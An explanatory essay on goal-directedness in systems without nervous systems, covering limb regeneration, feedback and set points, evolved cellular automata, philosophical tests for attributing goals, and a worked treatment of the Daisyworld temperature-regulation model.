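# Goal-directedness in evolved and simulated systems without nervous systems

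## Goals, feedback and systems without brains

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to reach or keep a particular state despite disturbances. Researchers disagree about whether a system needs more than that to count as goal-directed. The familiar examples are people and other animals, whose goals seem to depend on having a brain. But some systems without a brain or nerves also reach the same end state from many starting points and return to it after a disturbance. Biologists see something like this in growing and healing tissue. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software, see it in simulations simple enough to analyze: a model planet that holds its temperature steady, lists of numbers that sort themselves, patterns that travel across a grid, and simulated sheets of cells that form a pattern, repair it and sometimes lose it with age.

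In the general body plan that *The salamander limb* describes, a salamander has at most four digits on a forelimb and five on a hindlimb. Bryant and Gardiner (2016), in *The relationship between growth and pattern formation*, report that after amputation at any level except the bases of the digits, the limb regrows exactly the missing part, with a normal set of digits, and then stops. This needs explaining because no cell stores the number of digits. As Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues point out in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (2023), the anatomy that a group of cells rebuilds is too big and complex for any one of them to represent.

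Some limb cells have a chemical record of their own position. In Bryant and Gardiner's account, cells divide when they touch neighbours from a different part of the limb, and the new cells take up the positions in between. Each round of division shrinks the mismatch, and growth ends when none remains. Grafting experiments support this account. If an experimenter joins a left limb to a right stump, front and back cells meet at two places on the circumference, and an extra limb grows at each. A stump made of two front halves has no back cells for the front cells to meet, and it doesn't regrow.

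The number of digits seems to result from processes like these without being stored anywhere. In *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration*, Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues (2025) found part of the positional record in axolotls, a Mexican salamander. Cells on the rear side of the limb keep a gene called Hand2 switched on for life. After an amputation, Hand2 prepares them to produce Shh, a signal that drives growth, and Shh in turn boosts Hand2. When the researchers damaged Hand2, almost all the animals regrew fewer digits, including those that had started with the correct number. Evidence from embryos also suggests that the number isn't stored. In mice, according to *Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development*, interacting signals divide the early hand into repeating stripes that become digits, so the number depends on how many stripes fit. *Making and shaping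 endochondral and intramembranous bones* reports up to 14 digits in limbs that lack almost all of one group of patterning genes.

Axolotls do not always regrow a limb correctly. A cut through the bases of the digits produces missing, extra or fused digits. Saying that the new limb "stops growing" is also a simplification, because axolotls grow throughout life and the limb has to keep pace with the body. *The Regulation of Growth in Developing, Homeostatic, and Regenerating Tetrapod Limbs* describes the control of that growth as unknown. Cherubino and McCusker (2026), in *The cellular logic of limb regeneration*, consider it an open question how the cells rebuild only the missing structures instead of duplicating the whole limb.

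### Feedback

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room, compares it with the number on its dial, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. The heating warms the room, which changes the next reading. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the deviation. The number on the dial is the set point, the value to which a feedback process returns a variable. When such a process keeps a variable in the body within a range, physiologists call this homeostasis.

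*A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell et al., 2015) divides a feedback system into five parts: a sensor, a set point, an error detector that compares the sensor's reading with the set point, a controller that turns the error into a command, and effectors that carry it out. In a car's cruise control, the driver chooses the set point, a circuit compares it with the actual speed, and the throttle is the effector.

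Many feedback systems respond in proportion to the error, where a household thermostat only switches on or off. The physiologist Harold Hammel wrote down a law of this kind for body temperature in 1965, which Bechtel and Bich (2024) reproduce in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*. In simplified letters it reads

R − R₀ = α (T − S)

where T is the measured temperature, S the set point, R₀ the body's resting metabolic level and R the level it adopts in response. The constant α fixes the strength of the reaction. For a response that makes heat, such as shivering, α is negative, so that a body one degree too cold produces extra heat and a body two degrees too cold produces twice as much extra.

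Bechtel and Bich trace negative feedback to a water clock of the second century BCE, in which a float opened a valve whenever the water dropped too low, and to the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that teleological behaviour, meaning behaviour directed at an end, is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Wiener named the resulting field cybernetics. Philosophers have since proposed other tests for goals, some stricter.

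### Set points, attractors and represented goals

A system can keep returning to the same state without a set point. *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a lake. Rain flows in at a rate that doesn't depend on the lake's depth, while water flows out faster when the lake is deeper. If rain adds 10 centimetres a day and a tenth of the depth above the outlet drains away each day, the two flows balance at 100 centimetres. Adding another 50 centimetres raises the outflow to 15 a day while the inflow stays at 10, so the level sinks back toward 100. In general, with inflow r and a fraction k draining away each day, the level settles at r/k. The lake has no gauge and no stored value of 100, even though its level appears to be regulated.

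The settled level is an attractor, a state toward which a system moves from many nearby states. A thermostat has an attractor too, since the room drifts back to roughly the temperature on the dial. Unlike the lake, the thermostat uses a stored value to get there. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, one that lasts only while energy or matter keeps flowing through the system. Under this definition, a system can have a goal without a stored value.

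It is hard to tell from outside whether a system stores a target or settles passively into a balance. Speakman and colleagues imagine a 70-kilogram person who eats and burns 12 megajoules of energy a day. On 9 megajoules a day the person loses weight, but a lighter body burns less, and the loss stops once expenditure has also fallen to 9. Back on 12 megajoules, the person returns to exactly the old weight. An observer would say that the body had defended its weight, although nothing in the example stores a target. One test is to change the inflow permanently. Twice the rain makes the lake twice as deep, whereas a thermostat with enough heating power keeps its room at the same temperature through a colder winter. Another test is to measure how fast the system returns to its earlier state. In a starvation study of the 1940s, volunteers who had lost a quarter of their weight regained it faster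 than the passive model predicts, which suggests some active control. But a fixed set point can hardly explain why whole populations have grown heavier since the 1980s. Speakman and colleagues find both models inadequate for body fat.

Even when regulation is clearly active, nobody may be able to find the set point. In an engineered device, the set point usually sits in a physical part that can be adjusted. Hammel thought that a region of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, played this role for body temperature. Bechtel and Bich report that a later physiologist, Andrej Romanovsky, argued that the region does not compare body temperature with a set point. He preferred the term "balance point", meaning the point at which several independent loops happen to cancel. Others keep "set point" as a metaphor, saying that the body behaves as if it had an engineer's set point. This is an as-if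 goal, which an observer attributes to a system because it helps to predict the system, without claiming that the system has the goal.

A represented goal is a state inside the system that stands for a situation which doesn't yet hold. A stored number alone is not enough. *Towards the Self-constructive Brain* (2016) discusses an example from *Rana computatrix*, a computer model of a frog. When prey appears, the model produces a pattern of activity in its map of possible headings. This pattern stands for the prey being centred and within reach, even though the prey may still be off to one side. The pattern also depends on context, since it arises only when there is prey to catch. The boundary is not sharp, and one could argue that a thermostat's dial represents a warm room in the same sense, though very crudely, but the lake has no such state.

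### Grids of cells and artificial evolution

Several of the simulations run on cellular automata, which are grids of cells, each updated by a rule that depends on its neighbours. In the best-known one, John Conway's Game of Life, every cell is either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on if exactly three are. All cells update at once, repeatedly. Some starting arrangements die out and others stop changing. A group of five cells called the glider reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal, although the rule includes nothing about gliders or movement.

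Lenia, a later relative of the Game of Life, replaces on and off with any value between 0 and 1 and lets each cell respond to a wider neighbourhood. It also produces compact patterns that travel and hold their shape. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) treat each such pattern as an attractor. The attractor is a family of states, because the pattern counts as the same one wherever it is and whichever way it faces.

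Conway and Lenia's designer wrote their rules by hand. An evolutionary algorithm searches for a rule automatically, which helps when nobody knows how to write one that does the job. It starts with a population of candidate rules, usually random, then runs each one and scores it with a fitness function. It copies the high scorers, making small random changes, or mutations, in the copies, and repeats the process for many generations. Pio-Lopez and colleagues used 350 candidates and 250 generations. Each candidate had 100 time steps to turn a uniform sheet of cells into a target pattern of three coloured stripes, and its score was the percentage of cells that had the right colour. The researchers chose the target pattern but didn't write the rule that produces it.

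### What "without neural machinery" means

The salamander is only an illustration here, because it has a nervous system and needs it to regrow a limb. If a limb has no nerves when an experimenter amputates it, the mound of dividing cells that would build the new limb never forms, according to *Dorsoventral-mediated Shh induction is required for axolotl limb regeneration*. The simulated systems have no brain, no nerves, and no cells specialized for carrying signals over a distance.

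Some of these systems contain artificial neural networks, which makes the phrase "without neural machinery" slightly awkward. Such a network is a formula that multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sums through simple functions, often in several layers. A cellular automaton whose update rule is a small network of this sort, usually the same one in every cell, is called a neural cellular automaton. In the tissue of Pio-Lopez and colleagues, the network has 11 inputs, including the cell's energy and stress at the current and previous steps. Its four outputs set how many signalling molecules the cell releases and how far its channels to adjoining cells open.

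The networks stand in for gene regulation, in which genes switch one another on and off and so control what a real cell does. Pio-Lopez and colleagues use neural networks because they are a convenient way to encode a cell's behaviour and, they say, are equal in power to gene-regulatory networks. A sceptic could still object that equal power concerns what a system could compute in principle, and that a network with four hidden layers may well compute something that no living cell does.

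A more specific objection is that the modellers include an error among the network's inputs. This error is the percentage by which the cell's own patch, the connected cells of its colour, differs in size from one finished stripe. A cell in a patch four-fifths of the right size receives the number 20. A thermostat would need a sensor and an error detector to produce that number, but here the program supplies it. Each cell also receives more energy the closer its stripe comes to the target, which gives it a second source of information about the target. The size error by itself doesn't indicate which colour belongs where, and a way of using it still had to evolve. The model is therefore decent evidence that cells can build a pattern together when they are kept informed of their error, but weaker evidence about how a real tissue would get that information.

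### What to ask of each system

The simulation papers use "goal" in a minimal, cybernetic sense. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* defines goals as states of affairs that a control system tries to achieve and maintain despite obstacles. Pio-Lopez and colleagues use the word to mean that certain systems can spend effort to reduce their distance from a set point, without implying self-awareness. Their work builds on the framework in Levin's (2022) *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, which rejects any sharp line between true cognition and the "as if" kind. A great many things have goals in this minimal sense, so saying that a system has one tells us little. We can learn more by asking five questions about the details.

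A description of a system's goal has to be precise enough for someone to check whether the system has reached it. This can take work. For example, Cool and colleagues had to invent a numerical distance between patterns, and a cut-off, before they could say that a disturbed Lenia pattern had recovered.

The goal may be stored in the update rule, in an input that the programmer supplies, or in an identifiable part, such as the dial. It may also be spread over many cells, none of which holds the whole goal, or not be stored anywhere, as in the lake.

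*A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose goal a designer assigns, with a living organisation, which generates its own most basic goal of continuing to exist. Artificial evolution fits neither case neatly, because a person writes the fitness function but selection shapes the systems that evolve.

Calling a system "robust" means very little without a list of the perturbations it recovers from. A perturbation is a change that someone imposes on a system from outside to see whether and how it recovers. A lake recovers from a bucket of water but not from a change of climate, and a salamander's limb recovers from a cut through the upper arm but not reliably from one at the base of the digits.

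According to its makers, the striped tissue as a whole has the goal of forming the stripes, while each cell has only the goal of staying alive. They argue that evolution expanded the cells' goal into the tissue's goal. A more cautious reader might say that forming the stripes was always the programmers' goal.

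## Tests for saying that a system has a goal

Whether the striped tissue has a goal of its own, or only its programmers do, depends on what it takes to have a goal. Philosophers and biologists have proposed several tests, which give different results even for very simple systems, partly because people use the word "goal" for different things. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, defines a goal attribution as a statement of the form "the goal of x is y", where x is usually something an organism does, and finds such statements in three separate debates.

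The oldest debate, from the middle of the twentieth century, is about the many processes in living things that head for a particular end, such as a tadpole turning into a frog or a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched. Researchers who study animal behaviour use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for acts that result from a mental representation of the goal, and argue about which animals are capable of them. Evolutionary biologists often write as if an organism were an agent trying to leave descendants. They may say, for example, that a female rat kills malformed pups because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them.

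In the oldest debate about goal-directedness, an insect flying toward a light counts as goal-directed, whereas students of animal behaviour use it as an example of mere instinct. Systems without nerves fall under the oldest debate, which is also the source of most of the tests.

### Behaviour

The most direct test is to watch what a system does. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They called active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for its own reaction, purposeful if an observer can interpret it as heading for a final condition, such as reaching a certain position relative to another object. A torpedo that steers toward its target meets this test, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition, even though the clockmaker had a purpose. They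 reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback.

A marble in a bowl is a standard challenge to tests of this kind. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and rolls back if flicked, but few people want to say that it has a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble because it doesn't supply the energy for its own motion. But that condition may exclude too much. Their own example of passive behaviour is a bird's soaring flight, and a vulture may well be soaring toward a carcass. Feedback also requires signals from the goal, but Okasha points out that a salmon can head for a stream that has dried up and so gives off no signals.

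The philosopher Ernest Nagel identified goal-directed systems by two patterns in their behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means reaching the same end state from different starting points. Persistence means returning to a path toward the end state after being pushed off it. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) illustrates both with a falcon, which flies to its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course if the prey moves. Nagel's own example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If a person drinks or sweats, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles adjust how fast they release water into it.

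The marble is also plastic and persistent. Nagel knew this and added that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers six versions of this idea and rejects them all. One version requires at least two independent variables. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band that stretches with the temperature meets this condition, but it has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum. Another version requires at least two independent forces that restore the system. A pendulum with a steel bob meets this condition if there is a magnet under the bob. Requiring the two forces to work together excludes this pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the amount of water in the blood.

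Nagel later required that the balance between disturbance and correction come from the system's own construction and not just from the laws of nature. In his example, once someone disconnects a steam engine's governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the governor's arms. Bedau replies that smashing a bowl likewise breaks the link between disturbance and correction for a marble inside it.

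Bedau concludes that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl doesn't benefit anything, not because the marble is too simple. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. This marble moves exactly as the first one does, but it helps the animal stay upright, so it is part of a goal-directed system. If Bedau is right, nobody can tell from motion alone whether a system has a goal.

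Alex Flint, who writes about AI safety, proposed a different definition in 2020 that includes the marble. He defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller target set, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The marble and the bowl together form a weak optimizing system, because the marble recovers from a push but a small barrier would stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the marble over barriers makes the system optimize more strongly, because it can then recover from more kinds of perturbation. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

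Grading systems by degree is a sensible response to the marble, but it counts very many systems as optimizing. *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts at a definition include any system moving toward an attractor, whereas people are usually interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive. Nagel similarly worried that if nearly every process that settles into a stable state has a goal, the concept no longer distinguishes anything.

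Death is a harder case because whether it counts as persistent depends on the definition. It is plastic, since every animal dies whatever its starting condition and however hard it tries to avoid death. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) defines persistence as the tendency to return to a trajectory after a perturbation. A patient who recovers from pneumonia leaves the path to death and rejoins it years later, which arguably meets that definition. Tugby's definition also requires the system to make compensating changes, and nothing in the patient's body compensates for the cure.

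Flint's definition requires the target set to be small, so whether it excludes death as a goal depends on how an observer describes an animal's states. It seems to exclude death if the states are arrangements of atoms, because far more of those arrangements are dead than living. But if the description includes only heart rate, death is a small target, since a living animal can be in many different states and a dead one in just one. The definition has no rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

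### Guidance from a larger field

Watching a system's behaviour doesn't reveal how it is plastic and persistent. Natural selection explains where such systems came from, but it doesn't guide the movements of a swimming bacterium. In Duke University's *Teleology*, the biologist Daniel McShea proposes that every goal-directed entity moves within a larger field that directs it.

For a bacterium, the field can be a chemical gradient. Sugar spreading from the middle of a dish is most concentrated near its source, so the bacterium can find its way there from almost anywhere in the dish. If it drifts off course, the gradient directs it back. Similarly, a torpedo follows the sound of a ship, and in Lee and McShea's example it returns to its course after a passing pod of whales diverts it. Cells in an embryo often migrate along chemical gradients. *Field goals* (2022) adds the example of a sunflower,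 which turns to follow the sun and would stop turning without sunlight.

This account suits systems without brains. It also removes an old puzzle about how a future state could guide present behaviour, because whatever guides the entity already exists and is larger than it. McShea adds that the entity must be free enough to wander, or there would be nothing to correct. McShea uses a helium balloon to show how a larger thing can direct a smaller one, but doesn't want to call the atoms inside it goal-directed. If someone moves the balloon three centimetres to the left, the atoms also move three centimetres to the left on average, although any one of them may briefly go right.

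Fields are everywhere, which is a problem for the theory. "Elusive but everywhere", an essay by the theory's proponents quoted in (Roughly) Daily, says the theory "even explains falling rocks". If a falling rock counts as goal-directed, it is hard to see why the marble wouldn't, with gravity as its field. Supporters may welcome such generality, but it brings back Nagel's worry.

A field is also not enough by itself, since a grain of sand in the sugar gradient does not move along it. Field theorists grant this. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a beetle that could not move away from a dung pile without its visual system, nerves and motor controls. The remaining disagreement is about whether the direction comes from the field or from the machinery that responds to it.

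*Living systems are targeted* (2025), which challenges field theory, groups it with theories that explain the ends of living things without norms, meaning standards of success or failure. The lack of norms might matter if, for example, someone set up a gradient of a useless chemical that the bacterium also followed. That gradient would direct the bacterium just as well as a sugar gradient does, and field theory alone would give no reason to call the journey a failure.

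### What past selection favoured

One such standard comes from history. On this view, the goal of a trait or behaviour is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart's goal is to pump blood, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has that goal. The salmon can likewise have the goal of reaching a stream that no longer exists, because selection favoured returning to such streams. The marble has no goal, because no process of selection produced its tendency to roll downward.

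However, a behaviour may respond to one thing and have evolved because of another. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they are keeping the brightness around them roughly constant. The philosopher Larry Wright, who introduced the example, thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. If a lamp lured the plankton toward a predatory fish, they would have achieved their goal if it is constant light, but not if it is the benefit that selection favoured.

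Artificial evolution can produce the same mismatch, even though the fitness function is a record of what selection rewarded. An evolved rule may respond to something that only correlated with a high score during evolution, and that correlation can fail in a new environment.

The historical test also makes present abilities irrelevant. A travelling pattern that someone finds by luck in a cellular automaton would have no goal, however well it recovered from damage. Tugby explains that theorists in Nagel's tradition reject this consequence because they think goal-directedness depends on how a system works now, so a system that arose by accident could have it. They also don't think a designer's intentions determine whether a system is goal-directed. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could pursue innocent people even though its designer never meant it to.

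### Self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the standard in the organism's present organisation. A living thing needs a constant supply of energy to maintain its state, and it uses some of that energy to produce and repair its parts. The parts depend on one another. The heart's function is to pump because the liver, lungs and blood vessels rely on pumping for their upkeep, and the heart in turn relies on them. The same reasoning gives a standard for how fast each part should work, so a person who hasn't taken a breath for two minutes needs to breathe faster.

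This account explains, without reference to an organism's ancestors, why the organism can do well or badly. A thermostat has no goal of its own under this test, because a warm room doesn't help the thermostat continue to exist.

The vortex over a bathtub drain is a harder case because it lasts only while water flows through it, and its motion helps to keep its shape. Barandiaran and Rama accept that some simple structures depend on a flow of energy in this way, but they distinguish organisms by their greater complexity and their ability to produce their own parts. Bedau instead argues that water sustains the vortex but isn't good for it, because a vortex, unlike a plant, has no interests. He concedes that explaining this difference would take a theory of value.

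Some goals also do nothing to keep the organism going. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) mention self-sacrifice, although they note that one could treat the colony's survival as the goal. Barandiaran and Rama can allow for other goals because they think that habits maintain themselves too. Repeating an act makes it easier to repeat, much as a river deepens the bed that channels it. They say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but that a web of habits can have its own conditions for continuing. However, their extension to habits relies on nerves and muscles, so it offers little help with systems that have neither.

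### Representation

Another view is that a system has a goal only if it represents that goal internally, as the model frog does when prey appears. In the simplest version, the system compares this representation with its actual condition and acts to reduce the difference. This makes failure to reach a goal easy to explain, because a salmon could still represent its stream after the stream had dried up.

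The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint, and that in many cases the program consists of instructions in DNA. Nagel objected that the knee reflex would then count as goal-directed. Okasha objects that the genome responds to its surroundings and isn't a fixed set of instructions. He thinks representation is a more promising basis for treating goal-directedness as an objective property.

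The tadpole is a difficult case for both views because it reliably becomes a frog, but it isn't clear that anything inside it represents one. Nagel saw no useful resemblance between a tadpole's genetic material and a desire or belief. Okasha replies that a representation needn't be conscious or even mental, though he accepts that it is more controversial to say that genes represent a body than that brains represent the world. Tugby finds it hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have representations.

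Psychologists look for representations in animals indirectly. Anthony Dickinson proposed a test in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the food unattractive. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. Dickinson also requires the animal to learn the change when a different action starts to produce the food. He argues that rats pass both tests, but Okasha considers the second requirement too strict.

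Clever behaviour alone can be misleading evidence of a goal. *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. They seem to study the route first, but experiments found that they pick a direction at each moment by checking for horizontal lines in their view, without planning. This rule happens to lead them to the prey.

### Usefulness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should ask whether treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires helps us to study it. He called this taking the intentional stance, and thought it was a mistake to ask whether the system really has them. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers. A biologist can say that they want the queen's offspring to survive instead, without supposing that a bee has any such thought.

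Okasha defends describing organisms as agents with goals because the description reflects a real feature of organisms. Most of a bee's traits evolved because they contribute to the same overall end, so describing the bee as an agent with one goal summarizes many facts.

Describing a system as having a single goal stops working when its traits serve different goals. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climbing benefits the parasite, which needs to get inside a sheep, while the ant's foraging still benefits the ant. A biologist who assumed that all this behaviour had one goal would misunderstand it. Similarly, explaining the spider's detour as a plan would hide the simple rule that produces it.

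These examples show that the usefulness of attributing a goal is more than a matter of taste, since the attribution can help or hinder. Attributing a goal to the marble adds nothing, because we can already predict from gravity where it will go. Bedau objects to accounts that make goals depend on human interest, since undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that interest nobody. This objection has less force against Dennett, who could reply that the intentional stance would work on those organisms if anyone tried it. Many people would call a goal attributed this way an as-if goal, but Dennett denied that there is a sharp line between as-if and genuine goals.

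### Why the same behaviour fits many goals

Okasha's main argument against purely behavioural tests is that several different goals can be compatible with everything a system does.

Tugby gives a detailed version of the problem, using an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. A cat is crouching in front of a mousehole, but nothing comes out. It is presumably waiting for a mouse, but its crouching would fit equally well with waiting for a bird. The obvious solution, asking what the cat would do in other circumstances, doesn't single out the mouse. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go for a bowl of cream, and it isn't crouching there to get cream.

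The same method can also miss a goal that the cat has. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but if one appeared, the owner would put down some salmon at the same moment and the cat would choose the salmon instead of chasing the mouse. We could say that the cat would catch the mouse unless something interfered, but nobody could list everything that might interfere. If interference means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim is trivially true.

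A system without a mind can also behave in a way that fits more than one goal. Imagine a thermostat set to 20 degrees that brings the room back to 20 whenever someone opens a window. Its goal could be to keep the room at 20, or just to keep its own sensor at 20. To test which, we put a candle beside the sensor, warming it by 5 degrees. The heating now stays off until the room has cooled to 15 and the sensor reads 20. We could conclude that the thermostat's goal was to keep its sensor at 20 and that it succeeded, or that its goal was to keep the room at 20 and the candle made it fail.

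Experiments still narrow the choice of explanations. If the thermostat kept switching on while its sensor was too hot, we would have to reject both explanations or suppose a fault. Explanations are hardest to tell apart when they involve two quantities that rise and fall together in the system's usual surroundings, as brightness and danger may for the plankton. *Defining optimization* points out that, at the extreme, someone could claim that a system was optimizing for whatever outcome it reached.

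Okasha concludes that we should look at internal factors. This helps, but perhaps less than he hopes. Someone who opens a thermostat will find a setting of 20, but can't tell from this whether 20 stands for the temperature of the room or of the sensor. To decide, they need to know something else, such as what the thermostat is for.

### The possibility of mistakes

Hill and colleagues center their proposal on the argument that goal-directed activity always has standards, so it can go wrong as well as right. An action can happen at the wrong time, for instance, or be too weak. They try to describe such activity without assuming anything about its cause, so a system can be goal-directed in their sense without an inner state that represents its goal.

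Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting, which prevents dangerous blood loss. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, can't detect an injury directly. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, meaning something physical that indicates an event requiring action. Markers such as the stretching of the stomach also help to end a meal. Nutrients can take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that kept eating until they arrived would eat far too much.

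Markers let organisms act in time, but they also make mistakes possible. The amino-acid sequence that triggers clotting at an injury can also be present on a fatty plaque in an artery, where it triggers a clot that may block the artery even though there is no injury. The immune system can mistake the body's own molecules for signs of infection. Other organisms can also exploit markers. A Venus flytrap, for example, attracts flies by giving off a smell like food.

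Hill and colleagues argue that a purely physical description can't identify mistakes in clotting. A very different sequence would work equally well if it started clotting reliably and on time after an injury, while a slightly altered one might start too late and prove fatal. The two differ in how well they serve the goal of preventing blood loss. A marble that sticks to chewing gum halfway down a bowl hasn't made a mistake, because no comparable standard applies to it.

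A sceptic could say that the platelets on the plaque made no mistake, because they responded to the sequence as platelets always do. To call the response a mistake, Hill and colleagues have to assume that clotting is for preventing blood loss. They make this assumption openly, starting from goals such as survival and asking readers to accept only that such goals exist. That is reasonable for animals, but a simulated system may have nothing resembling survival at stake, so the standard for a mistake must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the fitness function or the programmer. The possibility of mistakes is therefore better as an extra requirement than as a complete test. Under this requirement, anyone who attributes a goal to a system must explain what failure would be and why it would be a failure for the system, not only for the observer.

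Simulations make some of the evidence for these tests much easier to collect. An experimenter can restart the system from thousands of states, save every generation of its evolution and read every number it stores. The table lists the evidence each test needs and the result of applying it to the marble.

| Test | Evidence needed | Does the marble have a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs from many starting points and after specified perturbations; for Flint's definition, also a way to compare the sizes of the target set and the basin | Yes by persistence and plasticity; weakly by Flint's definition; no for Rosenblueth and colleagues, because the marble is passive |
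| Larger field | A surrounding field, and a change in the entity's path when someone moves or removes that field | Probably yes, with gravity as the field |
| Past selection | A record of the effects that helped earlier versions to reproduce | No |
| Self-maintenance | Signs that the system's parts depend on the outcome, such as decay when someone prevents it | No |
| Representation | An inner state that stands for the outcome and guides the system toward it | No |
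| Usefulness | Better predictions or explanations than a description without goals provides | No, because gravity is enough |
| Possibility of mistakes, as an extra requirement | A standard of success that doesn't simply restate what the system does, and cases that fall short of it | No |

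## Daisyworld, a planet that regulates its temperature

Daisyworld is a mathematical model of a planet whose only life is two kinds of daisy, one black and one white. James Lovelock devised it to defend the Gaia hypothesis, his proposal that life on Earth helps keep the planet habitable. Critics, including the biologists Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins, had objected that organisms would need foresight to do this. *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) gave the equations and showed that the daisies keep the temperature steady without any controller. Watson and Lovelock warned that their planet was fictional and that extrapolating from it to the Earth was "rather tenuous".

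The planet's sun slowly brightens. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than bare ground, so they are warmer than their surroundings, while white daisies reflect more and are cooler. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C. On a cold planet, the black daisies therefore grow faster, and as they spread they warm the planet. On a hot planet, the white daisies grow faster and cool it.

### The equations

Let b and w be the fractions of the surface under black and white daisies, and x = 1 − b − w the fraction that is bare. The two areas change at the rates

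db/dt = b (xβ_b − γ)

dw/dt = w (xβ_w − γ)

Here γ is the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3. The growth rate β depends on the temperature T of the daisies' own patch of ground:

β = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − T)²

Growth peaks at 1 when the patch is at 22.5 °C and falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. Multiplying it by x makes daisies spread more slowly when less bare ground is left.

The planet's albedo A is the fraction of sunlight that it reflects. Black daisies reflect a quarter, bare ground half and white daisies three quarters, so

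A = 0.25b + 0.5x + 0.75w

The planet's temperature T_e follows from the condition that it radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

σ (T_e + 273)⁴ = SL (1 − A)

S is 917 watts per square metre, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in the same units), and L is the brightness of the sun, with 1 as the standard value. Finally, each patch is warmer or cooler than the planet according to its colour:

T_b = T_e + 20 (A − 0.25)

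T_w = T_e + 20 (A − 0.75)

Watson and Lovelock used this last pair to approximate a fourth-power law, with an error of less than 2 °C in most cases. The number 20 represents how well the patches are insulated from one another. If it were zero, heat would spread evenly, and a daisy's colour would make no difference to its own growth. In *Daisyworld*, a review of the model and its descendants, Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) report that the two kinds of daisy stop regulating the planet together if heat flows perfectly between patches or doesn't flow at all.

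### The steady state by hand

Suppose both kinds survive and their areas have stopped changing. Then xβ_b = γ and xβ_w = γ, so both must be growing at the same rate. The growth curve is symmetrical about 22.5 °C, which leaves two possibilities: the patches have the same temperature, or they lie equally far from 22.5 °C on opposite sides. They can't have the same temperature, because subtracting one local equation from the other gives

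T_b − T_w = 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10

The black patches must therefore be at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C. The calculation doesn't involve L, so these temperatures are the same however bright the sun is.

At 5 degrees from the optimum, β is about 0.918. Bare ground then takes up 0.3/0.918, or about 33% of the planet, and daisies take up the other 67%. A brighter sun changes only how the two kinds divide that 67% between them. Bare ground, whose albedo is midway between theirs, stays at exactly 22.5 °C. The planet's temperature is the average over all three surfaces:

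T_e = 27.5b + 17.5w + 22.5x = 22.5 + 5 (b − w)

This explains an odd result, that the planet cools as its sun brightens. The extra sunlight at first warms every patch, which brings the white daisies closer to their optimum and takes the black ones further from it. White daisies replace black ones until the patches are back at 17.5 °C and 27.5 °C. By then the cooler patches make up more of the planet, so the average is lower than before. Solving the equations at three levels of brightness gives these values:

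| Brightness L | Black daisies | White daisies | Planet with daisies | Planet without daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% | 12% | 24.6 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 1.0 | 27% | 40% | 21.8 °C | 26.9 °C |
| 1.3 | 3% | 64% | 19.5 °C | 47.2 °C |

### Where regulation fails

Exchanging black daisies for white ones regulates the temperature only while both are present. In the steady state, w is zero at L ≈ 0.74 and b is zero at L ≈ 1.36. Wood and colleagues, using the fourth-power law, give 0.75 and 1.38.

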